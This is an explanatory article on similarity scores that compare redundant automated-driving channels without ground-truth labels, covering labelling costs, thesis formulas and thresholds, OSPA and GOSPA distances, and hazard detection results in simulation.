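# Similarity-based metrics for assessing automated driving without ground-truth labels

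## What is being compared, and why without labels?

Similarity-based metrics for automated driving measure how closely the outputs of two driving systems on the same vehicle match at the same moment. The usual way to test a driving system is to compare its output with a trusted record of what was on the road, but people still do much of the work of making such records. A similarity score uses the second system's output instead, which makes it practical to compute on every frame (one time step of a recording) of every journey. However, if both systems make the same mistake, their outputs match and the score is high.

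### Outputs, channels and ground truth

A driving system takes readings from its sensors, typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software uses these readings to build a world model, which describes where the vehicle is, which road users and obstacles surround it, and how they are likely to move. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats a list of objects as the core of this model. The list can leave out a road user or contain errors in an object's state, such as its speed, or in its class, as when the software mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist. The software then produces a planned path, which *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024) defines as the intended trajectory of the ego vehicle, the vehicle the system controls.

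An automated driving system can identify the objects around it correctly and still forecast their movements incorrectly. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a road test in which the software detected and tracked a pedestrian at a T-junction but failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross. The vehicle did not slow down, and the human driver took over. Two systems can likewise agree on the objects but differ on the forecast, so the result of comparing them depends on which output an engineer compares.

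The systems being compared are called channels. Each channel consists of a set of sensors and the software that turns their readings into a world model. A complete channel also plans a path. The channels of one vehicle share the actuators that steer and accelerate it, but they may otherwise have little in common. Fu and colleagues report that Mobileye's design has one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and that each builds its own world model.

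Manufacturers first added channels to survive faults, such as a flipped bit in a memory cell. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 disengagements (moments when automated driving ended and a human took over) in the 2021 reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the system misreads the scene or plans badly, caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. This is the reason to compare two working channels. The comparison requires both to run all the time, but Selva Kumar notes that most automated vehicles keep the second channel as a cold backup, which starts only when the first one fails.

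Here, ground truth means a trusted record of what was actually on the road. Hoss and colleagues reserve the term for a perfect description of the world and call any real record a reference, meaning an approximation from a better system than the one under test. People usually produce such a record by drawing boxes around objects in the recorded camera images and lidar points, often starting from boxes that offline software proposes after running back and forth through the recording. Satellite positioning can locate a road user to within a few centimetres, but only if that road user carries the equipment. Drones record the scene from above, where objects hide one another less.

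A careful record can take a lot of work. For *Drones as Annotators* (Zhu, Wang and Feng, 2026), trained annotators drew more than 400,000 boxes on 6,145 frames from a single intersection, and the boxes went through three rounds of review. To get a check free of annotation error, the team also drove a second instrumented vehicle through the scene, taking its position from its own lidar and its dimensions from the manufacturer's specifications.

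Such checks are useful because human labels contain mistakes. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (Chen, Khaitan and Djuric, 2026) reports a half-hidden Volvo whose label was 0.62 metres too short. It also reports a pickup truck in the public Waymo dataset whose label was 0.92 metres too tall, apparently because the annotator had included the antenna.

### The labelling burden

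*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled frames it would take to show by direct testing that an automated vehicle's perception software is safer than a human driver. The estimate ranges from 1.5 trillion to 23,000 trillion frames. The range is wide because the estimate is the product of five quantities, each with a favourable and an unfavourable value.

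| Quantity | Favourable value | Frames so far | Unfavourable value | Frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident, human driver | 250 million km | – | 2.5 billion km | – |
| Spacing of labelled frames | one per 10 m | 25 billion | one per metre | 2.5 trillion |
| Statistical confidence | 95% (×3) | 75 billion | 99.99% (×9.2) | 23 trillion |
| Required gain over human safety | ×10 | 750 billion | ×100 | 2,300 trillion |
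| Share of tolerable risk left to perception | one half (×2) | 1.5 trillion | one tenth (×10) | 23,000 trillion |

The first row uses 2019 figures for German traffic, in which 3,046 people died, or four per billion kilometres. The confidence factor is derived from the chance of driving *N* kilometres without a fatal accident, which is (1 − *p*)^*N* if the chance of a fatal accident is *p* per kilometre. For this chance to fall below a level α, the test has to cover at least −ln(α)/*p* kilometres. With α at 5%, this is about three times the average distance between fatal accidents, and it is enough only if no fatal accident occurs during the test.

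Gottschalk and colleagues describe most of the remaining values as ad hoc. They sample frames by distance because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, and little of this correlation should remain after ten metres of driving. They count frames without other road users in full because fatal accidents with driving software have begun in scenes that a person would have called harmless. A test that counted injuries instead of deaths would need roughly a hundredth of the data, which is still some 15 billion frames in the favourable case.

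Labelling one frame by hand takes between 5 minutes, for boxes, and 90 minutes, for assigning a class to every pixel. In the favourable case, at 5 minutes per frame, the work would take 125 billion hours, which Gottschalk and colleagues price at 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. For the unfavourable case, their table gives 518,000 trillion euros and their text a tenth of that, both too large to be meaningful as budgets.

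These estimates date from 2021 and assume that people do all the labelling, at 2019 wages. Automatic labelling has since greatly reduced the cost. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people would need 2,502 hours to label the 70,000 training images of a driving dataset, at seven seconds a box. An off-the-shelf vision-language model labelled them in 0.31 hours on one graphics processor, for 29 cents. At that rate, labelling the favourable 1.5 trillion frames would cost about six million dollars.

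The best automatic labels for the driving images reached an F1 score of only 0.499 against the human labels. F1 combines the share of machine boxes that are right with the share of human boxes that the machine found. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.5 means that half of the machine's boxes were wrong and that it missed half of the objects. These labels came from general-purpose models working on single images, and methods built for driving can draw on better evidence. Zhu and colleagues, who combined a drone's view with lidar on the ground, found that detectors trained on their automatic labels stayed competitive with detectors trained on human ones, as long as the test did not require the boxes to fit very tightly.

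By 2026 the field had divided labelling between machines and people. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) regards automatic labelling as the only viable option at the scale of a vehicle fleet, but keeps small, high-quality sets as the standard for evaluation. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) follows this pattern. Its automatically labelled training sets run to 2,000 sequences, and people annotated all 58 of its validation scenarios. The division is not strict, though. *Foundation4D* (2026) evaluates perception on labels that a pipeline generates from lidar points, automatically produced object tracks and the output of two image-segmentation models. Chen and colleagues at the trucking company Aurora still describe 3D labelling as a manual and costly bottleneck, in which human labellers start from machine-made boxes.

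Labels have become much cheaper, but the reasons to distrust them have not diminished as much. An automatic label is the output of another model, so scoring a channel against it still means comparing two systems that may share errors.

### Four outcomes on one frame

Suppose that a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead, and that channels A and B each report what is there.

| Outcome | Channel A | Channel B | Result of the comparison |
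|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | pedestrian | pedestrian | agreement |
| One wrong | pedestrian | nothing | disagreement |
| Both wrong, differently | cyclist | nothing | disagreement |
| Both wrong, alike | nothing | nothing | agreement |

The last two rows are joint errors, and the last is a matching error. If the pedestrian is absent and both channels report an empty crossing, both are correct and the similarity score is 1. If the pedestrian is there at dusk in dark clothes and both channels miss the figure, their outputs are the same as for the empty crossing, so the score is still 1. No similarity formula can distinguish these cases, because the score depends only on the outputs of A and B, not on what was on the crossing.

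If the channels answer only yes or no (is anything there?), the third row disappears, and every joint error is a matching error. With richer outputs, two channels can be wrong in different ways, but it is also less obvious what counts as the same answer. Two boxes around one pedestrian never coincide exactly, so somebody has to set a tolerance. The same difficulty arises with ground truth. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) gives the example of a system that detects only the rear end of a long truck. Common matching rules count this as two errors, a missed truck and a ghost object, although the system has located the part of the truck that matters to the vehicle behind it.

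The agreement rate over many frames combines the cases in the first and last rows of the table. If two channels agree on 990 of 1,000 frames, at least one channel was wrong on each of the other ten. The comparison does not show which one, and any number of the 990 agreements could also be errors.

### Three uses, three standards of evidence

The least demanding use is a warning during the drive. In *The Safety Shell* (2023), several channels run in parallel, each possibly able to continue the journey, and an arbiter weighs their risks and picks one at every time step. Fu and colleagues propose a similar pattern, in which the channels check one another using their world models and planned paths. The comparison has to be quick; Selva Kumar allowed 25 milliseconds for his whole monitoring module. It also has to raise the alarm often enough when something is wrong, though not every time, and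 rarely enough otherwise that the vehicle remains usable. If the channels make the same error, there is no warning, but the passengers are no worse off than in a vehicle without the comparison, provided that nobody has relaxed another safeguard because the channels agree. One cautious design that Fu and colleagues describe lets the vehicle plan only through space that both channels report as free, which protects a pedestrian unless both channels miss them.

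Searching fleet data for problems is slower work and has different requirements. Selva Kumar's scheme collects data from vehicles on the road, analyses it in the cloud and uses the findings in software updates. His similarity scores serve as safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with a threshold that help check whether a claim in the vehicle's safety case still holds. For this purpose, a score only has to rank frames better than chance, so that engineers spend their time on the interesting ones. A false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time. Errors that the compared outputs share are more serious because they never reach the reviewer, and a team that fixes only what the comparison flags could improve its software for years without fixing them.

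A release decision needs an actual error rate, and the missing row of the table can decide the result. Under the assumptions of Gottschalk and colleagues, the tolerable rate of fatal accidents due to perception lies between one in 5 billion and one in 250 billion kilometres. A matching error far too rare to appear in a pilot project could account for the entire tolerable rate. Redundancy would greatly reduce the test data needed if the channels' errors were independent, but someone has to demonstrate that independence.

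Hoss and colleagues discuss using the majority vote of several sensor systems as the reference, to keep the human effort feasible over billions of kilometres. If most of the systems detect a road user and one does not, the miss counts as a failure of that one system. In 2021 they knew of no published implementation on real vehicle data. They also warn that errors in an automatic reference, rare enough to ignore in a small trial, become likely to matter over the distances that a safety argument needs. If most of the systems miss a pedestrian, their error goes uncounted, and the one system that did detect the pedestrian is wrongly recorded as having detected a ghost object.

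## How are the similarity scores computed?

In his TU Delft thesis, written with the chipmaker NXP, Selva Kumar gives a formula for each of his similarity scores. The scores run from 0 to 1 and serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. His main claim is that the ego vehicle gets from point A to point B safely. It rests on four narrower claims: the channels accurately locate the ego vehicle, accurately detect the objects around it, correctly predict their motion, and generate a safe trajectory.

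These claims are about accuracy, but most of the scores measure only whether two channels are consistent. Selva Kumar takes a score of 1 to mean that the vehicle fully satisfies the corresponding claim, which is wrong whenever the channels share an error.

The data each channel supplies also limit the comparison. Each channel reports the location, shape, size, velocity and orientation of the ego vehicle and every object, along with the ego vehicle's planned trajectory and each object's predicted trajectory. These data do not include object class, and none of the scores compares classes. If channel A detects a pedestrian where channel B detects a cyclist, every score can still be high as long as the boxes and predicted movements are similar.

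### From distances and angles to scores

The ego location score is 1/(1 + *D*), where *D* is the distance between the two positions that the channels report for the ego vehicle. Identical positions score 1, positions one metre apart score 0.5, and positions ten metres apart score 0.09. The score depends on the unit of length, because the 1 in the denominator stands for one metre. It falls more slowly as the distance grows, dropping by 0.5 over the first metre but by only 0.04 between ten and twenty metres.

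To detect positions that jump around, a second check computes the variance of the last five location scores, which cover half a second. If four of the scores are 1, the variance exceeds its limit of 0.05 once the fifth falls below 0.5, so a single jump of more than a metre is enough to exceed the limit. The check works less well when the channels are already far apart. If their disagreement alternates between ten and twenty metres, the scores barely change and the variance stays below 0.001, but the location score is then low enough to trigger the alarm on its own.

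For headings, the score is 1 − *θ*/π, where *θ* is the angle between the two directions in radians. Equal headings score 1, perpendicular headings score 0.5, and opposite headings score 0.

The object count score is 1/(1 + Δ*N*), where Δ*N* is the difference between the numbers of objects that the two channels report. A difference of one object gives a score of 1/2, whether the channels report one and two objects or thirty and thirty-one. The formula uses only the totals, so it cannot show whether the channels have found the same objects.

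For the other object scores, Selva Kumar pairs an object from one channel with an object from the other if the two lie within a set distance of each other. Each pair gets a location score and an orientation score from the formulas above, and an area score, which is the smaller area divided by the larger.

The areas are calculated with the shoelace formula, which requires only the corners of each outline. For each corner in order around the outline, the formula multiplies its *x* by the next corner's *y* and subtracts its *y* times the next corner's *x*. The area is half the absolute value of the sum of these results. The area score does not depend on shape, so a box of two by four metres and one of one by eight metres score 1 because their areas are equal. Each of these scores is averaged over all pairs to give the result for the frame.

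### Trajectories and planned paths

A trajectory is a sequence of waypoints. To compare two of them, Selva Kumar computes the distance *Dₙ* between their *n*th waypoints, turns it into a score of 1/(1 + *Dₙ*) and multiplies this by a weight. The first waypoint has a weight of 1, and each later weight is 5% smaller than the one before:

similarity = Σ *wₙ*/(1 + *Dₙ*) ÷ Σ *wₙ*, with *wₙ* = 0.95^(*n* − 1)

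The weights favour the early waypoints, which matter more for the vehicle's immediate decisions. The 5% was chosen from observation and can be adjusted. Its effect is modest. In a trajectory of 20 waypoints, the first ten carry 63% of the total weight, compared with 50% if all counted equally. As a result, two plans that coincide for their first ten waypoints have a similarity of at least 0.63, above the alarm threshold of 0.6, even if they then turn in opposite directions.

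When he compares an object's predicted trajectories, he extends the shorter one to last as long as the longer one. For the ego vehicle, he compares only the period that both plans cover. He lists the ego trajectory score under the claim about predicting other objects, but it compares the vehicle's own plans and is more relevant to the claim about a safe trajectory.

The planned-path scores use a different measure, the discrete Fréchet distance. It is usually illustrated with a man walking his dog. Each follows a separate path from start to finish and may pause but not turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both of them finish. In the discrete version, the paths are lists of points, and the man and dog step from one point to the next.

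The calculation fills in a grid with one row for each point of path A and one column for each point of path B. Starting at the top left, it gives each cell a value, which is the shortest leash that lets the walkers reach that pair of points. The walkers could have come from the cell above, to the left or diagonally above left, so the calculation takes the smallest of those cells' values. The new cell's value is either this number or the distance between its own two points, whichever is larger. The value in the last cell is the Fréchet distance.

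Suppose channel A plans to drive ten metres straight ahead. Channel B plans the same, except for a two-metre swerve to the side halfway along, around an obstacle that A has not detected. Each cell below gives the distance in metres between the two points, followed by the running value.

| | B: start | B: halfway, 2 m to the side | B: end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: start** | 0 / 0 | 5.4 / 5.4 | 10 / 10 |
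| **A: halfway** | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 |
| **A: end** | 10 / 10 | 5.4 / 5.4 | 0 / 2 |

The two plans end at the same point, but two walkers following them would need a leash of at least two metres. The Fréchet distance *F* is therefore 2, and the score, 1/(1 + *F*), is 0.33. The weighted trajectory formula gives them 0.78 because it averages the swerve with two waypoints that match perfectly. With the thresholds in the thesis, only the planned-path score would raise an alarm.

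The Fréchet distance counts a difference in length as a disagreement, because it always matches the last points of the two paths. If two paths follow the same straight line but one ends five metres further on, the distance between them is at least five metres and they score at most 0.17. This matters on Selva Kumar's test bench because LAV, one of its two driving programs, plans longer paths by default than the other, TransFuser. The Fréchet distance also ignores timing, so two paths can match even if one plan has the vehicle cross a junction three seconds later than the other.

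To compare channels with this measure, he first shifts their paths to start at the same point, which removes any disagreement about where the vehicle is. He also uses the measure within one channel, comparing the newest plan with up to ten earlier ones over the stretch they share and giving older plans less weight. This shows whether the channel keeps changing its planned route. His check on motion prediction also uses only one channel. It is the share of the channel's objects that have moved as the channel predicted one cycle earlier.

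### What the thresholds allow

Each threshold corresponds to a distance, an angle or a ratio, found by solving the score's formula for that quantity. If the score is 1/(1 + *D*), a threshold of *s* permits a distance *D* of up to 1/*s* − 1.

| Score | Supporting claim | Threshold | Disagreement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego location | ego vehicle located accurately | 0.6 | 0.67 m |
| Ego orientation | ego vehicle located accurately | 0.8 | 36° |
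| Object count | objects detected accurately | none | any |
| Object location | objects detected accurately | 0.5 | 1 m on a single pair |
| Object orientation | objects detected accurately | 0.6 | 72° on a single pair |
| Object area | objects detected accurately | 0.6 | one area 60% of the other |
| Object trajectory | motion predicted correctly | 0.6 | 0.67 m at every waypoint |
| Ego trajectory | motion predicted correctly | 0.6 | 0.67 m at every waypoint |
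| Planned path, between channels | safe trajectory | 0.5 | 1 m |
| Planned path, within one channel | safe trajectory | 0.7 | 0.43 m |

Selva Kumar tuned these values by hand while watching the vehicle drive in a simulator, rather than deriving them from the risk of a collision. He used one test bench and one pair of driving programs, and he notes that a different system or environment may need different values.

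Some of the thresholds look generous in physical terms. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. A sideways disagreement of 0.67 metres uses up most of that margin. The same disagreement along the road would usually be harmless, but the formula treats both directions alike. Two headings 36 degrees apart lead to points six metres apart after ten metres of straight driving. Selva Kumar regards even a brief drop below the orientation threshold as hazardous, yet a disagreement of 30 degrees would not bring the score below it.

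He set no threshold for the object count because he reasoned that the presence or absence of objects does not by itself make a situation critical, although his results list violations of an object-count threshold. A strict limit would also have been awkward on his test bench. LAV can detect objects behind the vehicle but TransFuser cannot, so the count score drops whenever another car comes up from behind.

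His reason for being lenient on object location is less convincing. He argues that in a scene with many objects, small discrepancies could cascade and sharply lower the final score. But the final score is an average, so if every pair is 0.3 metres apart and scores 0.77, the frame also scores 0.77, whether it has two pairs or fifty. Wrong pairing is a more likely cause of low scores in crowded scenes, since an object with many neighbours can easily be matched to the wrong one.

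The pairing distance, which his description does not specify, also sets a minimum for the location score. No pair can be further apart than this distance, so neither a pair's score nor the average can fall below that minimum. With a pairing distance of one metre, for example, the minimum would be 0.5, and the average could never fall below the threshold, however badly the channels disagreed about the rest of the scene.

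### One frame in numbers

Suppose channel A reports a car and a pedestrian. Channel B reports the same car half a metre from where A reports it, and a van elsewhere. B has missed the pedestrian, and the van may or may not exist.

Both channels report two objects, so the count score is 1. The cars form a pair with a location score of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The pedestrian and the van are too far apart to form a pair. As the thesis describes it, the frame's location score is the average over pairs only, so the pedestrian and the van appear not to affect it, and the score is 0.67.

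The remaining object scores also depend on the car alone. If the two channels' headings for it differ by five degrees, the orientation score is 0.97. If one box is 4.5 metres long and the other 4.2 metres, with equal widths, the area score is 0.93. If the half-metre offset persists along the predicted trajectories, the trajectory score is 0.67. These scores all exceed their thresholds, so none of the object scores triggers an alarm about a pedestrian that one channel has missed. The planned paths might still reveal the miss if A brakes or steers for the pedestrian and B does not.

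The scores can improve even when the channels disagree more. Suppose that the pairing distance is three metres and B's van is two metres from A's pedestrian. The two form a pair, because pairing does not depend on class. Their location score is 0.33, which lowers the average to 0.5. The pedestrian covers about half a square metre and the van about eleven, so the average area score drops to 0.49 and raises an alarm. If the van then moves two metres further away, they no longer form a pair and both averages recover.

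Even among paired objects, an average can hide a single dangerous difference. If two channels give the same headings for nine cars but opposite headings for a tenth, the orientation score is 0.9, yet the tenth car could be coming straight at the vehicle. Also reporting the score of the worst pair in each frame would expose the difference with almost no extra computation.

False alarms over harmless differences also occur. If the long truck in Hoss's checklist is twelve metres long and one channel reports only the last four metres, the centres of the two boxes are four metres apart. The location score would be 0.2 and the area score 0.33, both well below their thresholds.

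If neither channel reports any objects, the thesis sets the object scores to 1. This is correct on an empty road, but a similarity average that includes many such frames will be high even if the channels seldom agree about road users. Reporting a separate average for frames with reported objects would avoid this.

### Comparisons that ignore extra points

The problem of ignored objects also arises in comparisons of point clouds, which are sets of points in space that a lidar records or that software estimates from camera images. In *Evaluation of four point cloud similarity measures*, Berens, Elser and Reischl (2021) derive conditions that such a comparison has to meet and examine several measures against them. Erroneous points do not affect one of these, the ratio measure, so a cloud could contain points where nothing exists without scoring any worse. Berens and colleagues therefore introduce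 a new measure, the average ratio. An average over paired objects has the same defect as the ratio measure, since a ghost object without a partner does not change it.

They also examine the Chamfer distance, which takes each point in one cloud, finds the nearest point in the other, and averages these distances in both directions. Every point contributes to the score, so in the worked frame the missed pedestrian would add its distance to the nearest object that B reports. This distance could be large or small, depending on what else was nearby.

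Comparing the raw points instead of the detected objects would avoid pairing, but it would measure the similarity of the sensor data rather than of the world models. *Comprehensive Assessment of LiDAR Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared real lidar scans of static scenes with simulated scans from the same positions. Of the measures in the study, a version of the Chamfer distance that accounts for point density correlated best with the results of perception methods. Although the geometry differed only slightly, the classes that a perception model assigned to each part of the real and simulated scans overlapped by only 21% on average. Similar sensor data can thus lead to quite different world models, so the comparison has to include the outputs on which the vehicle acts.

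### Distances that count unmatched objects

Work on tracking several objects at once offers a more direct remedy. In *A Consistent Metric for Performance Evaluation of Multi-Object Filters*, Schuhmacher, Vo and Vo (2008) propose the optimal subpattern assignment (OSPA) distance, a single number for the distance between a set of true objects and a set of estimated ones, even if the sets differ in size. They designed it to be a metric in the mathematical sense, have a physical meaning, capture errors in both the number of objects and their positions, and be easy to compute.

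OSPA first assigns each object in the smaller set to a different object in the larger one, choosing the combination with the smallest total distance. It caps each distance at a cut-off *c* and charges *c* for every object left over. It then averages over the larger set. For sets of *m* and *n* objects, with *m* no larger than *n* and assigned distances *dᵢ*, the formula is

OSPA = [(Σ min(*dᵢ*, *c*)^*p* + (*n* − *m*) *c*^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

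With *p* = 1, this is an ordinary average in metres. A larger *p* gives more weight to outliers, which helps with the averaging problem. With a cut-off of five metres, if nine of ten objects match exactly and the tenth is four metres off, the result is 0.4 metres for *p* = 1 and 1.26 metres for *p* = 2.

Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, object to OSPA's division by *n*. If the road is empty, OSPA gives the same distance for one false object as for ten. It also gives the same distance whether a tracker has missed an object or has missed it and reported a false one elsewhere. Their version, GOSPA, sums the errors without averaging, adds *c*^*p*/2 for every missed or false object, and then takes the *p*th root.

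In simulations with two real targets, a cut-off of 8 and *p* = 1, increasing the number of false targets from zero to ten raised the mean GOSPA distance from 4.55 to 44.49. OSPA, which cannot exceed the cut-off, rose from 2.27 to 7.04. Without the division, but with everything else unchanged, OSPA fell from 28.52 to 24 as the number of missed targets rose from zero to two with three false targets present, so missing more targets made the result look better. Halving the penalty for each unmatched object fixes this.

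Both distances are symmetric in the two sets, so they work equally well for comparing two channels. The table applies them to variations of the worked frame, with *c* = 5 metres and *p* = 1. In the first three rows, channel A reports a car and a pedestrian. The car in B's world model is always half a metre from where A reports it.

| Reports | Count score | Location score | OSPA | GOSPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
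| B: car, and pedestrian in the same place | 1 | 0.83 | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
| B: car only | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.75 m | 3 m |
| B: car, and a van elsewhere | 1 | 0.67 | 2.75 m | 5.5 m |
| A and B: car only, both miss the pedestrian | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |

In the third row, the count score is perfect and the location score is acceptable, but both distances are large. GOSPA also distinguishes the second row from the third, but it has no upper limit, so it does not convert easily into a score from 0 to 1. OSPA converts easily because it never exceeds *c*. The score 1 − OSPA/*c* would be 0.95 for the first row and 0.45 for the third.

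The choice of cut-off strongly affects the result. Schuhmacher and colleagues compared two tracking algorithms, one of which gave steadier estimates of the number of targets. With a cut-off of 30 metres, the average errors were about 11 metres for the steadier algorithm and 12 for the other. With 100 metres, they were 20 and 26. With 2,828 metres, the diagonal of the whole area, they were 300 and 500. Readers therefore need to know the cut-off to interpret a threshold on such a distance.

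These distances would also need adapting to driving. They penalize all unmatched objects equally, so a missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path counts no more than a missed parked car behind it. They would also raise constant alarms when comparing LAV with TransFuser unless the comparison excluded the area behind the vehicle, which only LAV covers. *GOSPA and T-GOSPA quasi-metrics for evaluation of multi-object tracking algorithms* (2025) extends GOSPA to quasi-metrics, which are distances that can depend on the order of the two sets. This makes sense if one set is the truth, because a missed object can then receive a larger penalty than a ghost. Between two channels, an object that only A reports could be a ghost from A or a miss by B, and there is no obvious reason to penalize one more than the other.

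Because OSPA and GOSPA are metrics, they obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two world models is at most the sum of their distances from the truth. In the third row of the table, the OSPA distance between the channels is 2.75 metres, so at least one of them must be 1.375 metres or more from the truth. Calculating this bound requires no labels. The averages over paired objects give no such bound, since they can be perfect even when the two world models differ.

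The inequality gives no upper limit on the error. In the fourth row, the channels are only half a metre apart, but both have missed the pedestrian. If A has the car in the right place, A's OSPA distance from the truth is 2.5 metres and B's is 2.75 metres.

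## What did the scores find in simulated driving?

A similarity score can show that two channels disagree, but the vehicle still has to follow one plan. Fu and colleagues propose a design called Daruma for choosing that plan. Daruma checks each channel's planned path for danger in every channel's world model. Selva Kumar added his similarity scores to an existing implementation of Daruma, and his hazard-finding software uses both the scores and Daruma.

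### Checking every plan in every world model

Three channels produce three plans and three world models, which can be paired in nine ways. For each pair, Daruma calculates how the risk of colliding, leaving the road or losing control changes over the next few seconds. Suppose there are only two channels. Channel A's world model shows a pedestrian ahead and its plan is to brake, while channel B's world model shows an empty road and its plan is to drive on.

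| | Risk in A's world model (pedestrian) | Risk in B's world model (empty road) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's plan: brake** | low | low |
| **B's plan: drive on** | high | low |

A's plan is safe in both world models, so an arbiter can choose it without knowing whether the pedestrian exists. If there is no pedestrian, the car stops unnecessarily. If both channels miss a real pedestrian, all four risks are low, as they would be on an empty road.

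Sometimes no plan is safe in every world model. Channel A might swerve around the pedestrian into a lane where only channel B reports an oncoming car, so the arbiter has to weigh the two risks. Daruma therefore combines the risks with other information, including similarity scores, fault reports and a preference for the channel best suited to the current road. Traffic rules can also change the result. If one channel plans to stop and another to accelerate, accelerating seems better for continuing the journey, but that plan's safety score can drop if the first channel also reports a red light.

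The design in *The Safety Shell* relies on the same cross-check, and Selva Kumar describes it as the first implementation of Daruma. The design uses the risks to calculate the last moment at which the vehicle could still switch to another channel or take evasive action. Waiting until then gives a channel time to correct a brief error. In numerical case studies, the vehicle was at least as safe with this design as with the alternatives, and automated driving was available more of the time.

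The version in the thesis estimates risk from the time to collision and the post-encroachment time. The time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their path and speed. The post-encroachment time is the gap between the moments when they would occupy the same spot.

### Three driving systems at one crossroads

Fu and colleagues tested the hypothesis behind Daruma, that sometimes some channels make an error while others do not, but they did not test Daruma itself. They used three systems that have driven real vehicles: Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot.

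The team ran the three systems one after another through identical simulated traffic because running them all at once would have required too much hardware. In these open-loop tests, a script drove the vehicle straight over a crossroads while each system observed without steering. Ten scenarios had random crossing traffic, and one had a vehicle ahead that turned left. The weather was clear and the traffic lights stayed green. Comparison with the simulator's ground truth revealed 42 errors.

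| Error | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Ghost object | – | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, orientation or size | 2 | 1 | – |
| Wrong class | 1 | 1 | – |
| Wrong predicted trajectory | 4 | – | – |
| Wrong location of the ego vehicle | – | 2 | – |
| Wrong drivable space | – | – | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 24 |

The totals are not a fair ranking of the systems, because this version of Autoware was built for parking and openpilot for highways. Also, only Apollo displayed predictions, so it was the only system that could be penalized for wrong ones.

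Apollo was the most capable system at the crossroads, but it made errors that other systems avoided. In one run, it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the vehicle's route, whereas Autoware tracked the cyclist from the edge of the crossroads. Apollo also overestimated the size of the vehicle ahead, while Autoware measured it correctly. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would cross the vehicle's path.

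These cases are enough to support the hypothesis, which claims only that such moments exist, but they do not show how often two or three systems were wrong at the same moment. The 23 missed objects could be 23 different road users, or they could include road users missed by more than one system. Because all three systems met identical traffic, matching the errors by scenario and time would give at least a rough count of joint errors.

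When the graphics processor was overloaded during the experiment, video frames dropped out and objects went undetected. The team moved the simulator to a separate machine for demanding runs. In a vehicle, a similar overload could cause channels that share a computer to miss objects at the same time.

### Two driving programs in six towns

Selva Kumar ran two channels, LAV and TransFuser, at the same time in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The vehicle followed one route in each of six towns. The routes totalled 8.2 kilometres and took about eight hours. The vehicle was stuck for part of this time, and the simulation may have run slower than real time. The roads were wet on every route, and the time of day ranged from noon to night.

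The software compared the channels ten times a second and looked for three types of hazard. The first was an inconsistent location, meaning the ego location score fluctuated too much. The second was tailgating, where at least one channel's plan would drive the ego vehicle into the vehicle ahead. The third was being tailgated, where at least one channel predicted that an object behind would hit the ego vehicle.

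The rules for the two tailgating hazards combine Daruma's safety score with a comfort score, which falls when the plan involves hard braking or acceleration. They also require a large gap, such as 0.5, between the object count score and the object location score. A vehicle following closely lowers the count score because only LAV detects objects behind the car. This signal would disappear if TransFuser could detect them too.

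With the example value, the rule could not detect a single follower either. One extra object gives a count score of 0.5, and the location score lies between 0 and 1, so the two scores cannot differ by more than 0.5. The software found most of the followers anyway, perhaps because it used a different value or because other unmatched objects increased the difference between the scores.

To evaluate the software, a person watched the recordings and listed the hazards. In the table, precision is the share of the software's alarms that matched a listed hazard, and recall is the share of listed hazards that the software found.

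| Hazard | Listed | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being tailgated | 73 | 69 | 4 | 6 | 92% | 95% |
| Inconsistent location | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Tailgating | 25 | 18 | 7 | 10 | 64% | 72% |
| All | 119 | 104 | 15 | 16 | 87% | 87% |

The thesis reports lower averages, 85% for precision and 82% for recall, because it weights the three types equally, even though being tailgated was by far the most common.

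Tailgating was the hardest type to detect. Some misses occurred because the vehicle ahead was so far away that the time to collision stayed long, so these cases may not have been hazards. False alarms occurred when the ego vehicle braked at red lights with another vehicle behind it. A turn across the predicted path of an oncoming vehicle caused another false alarm, and a pedestrian crossing the street caused one more.

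The computation was fast enough for use during a drive. On an automotive processor, the whole module took 14 to 16 milliseconds on average and exceeded its 25-millisecond limit in at most 0.03% of cycles. Computing the similarity scores took less than two milliseconds of that average.

### Hazards that existed only in the world models

The person counted the 119 hazards on a display that combined the two channels' world models. An object that both channels missed did not appear there, so the evaluation did not count it as a miss. In the third town, neither channel detected a vehicle that was tailgating the ego vehicle in the simulator, and the recall figure excludes it. Both programs also missed a bicycle on that route. Selva Kumar acknowledges that the software cannot identify a hazard if no channel detects the object involved.

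The combined display showed 98 instances of the two tailgating hazards, but at least 19 were not real. The thesis also counts these hazards from the simulator's own view of the road, which showed only 80, including one that was missing from the display. In the first town, for example, the channels misidentified dustbins and other stationary objects as road users following the vehicle. The software scored ten out of ten for detecting that the vehicle was being tailgated, but the simulator showed only six such events.

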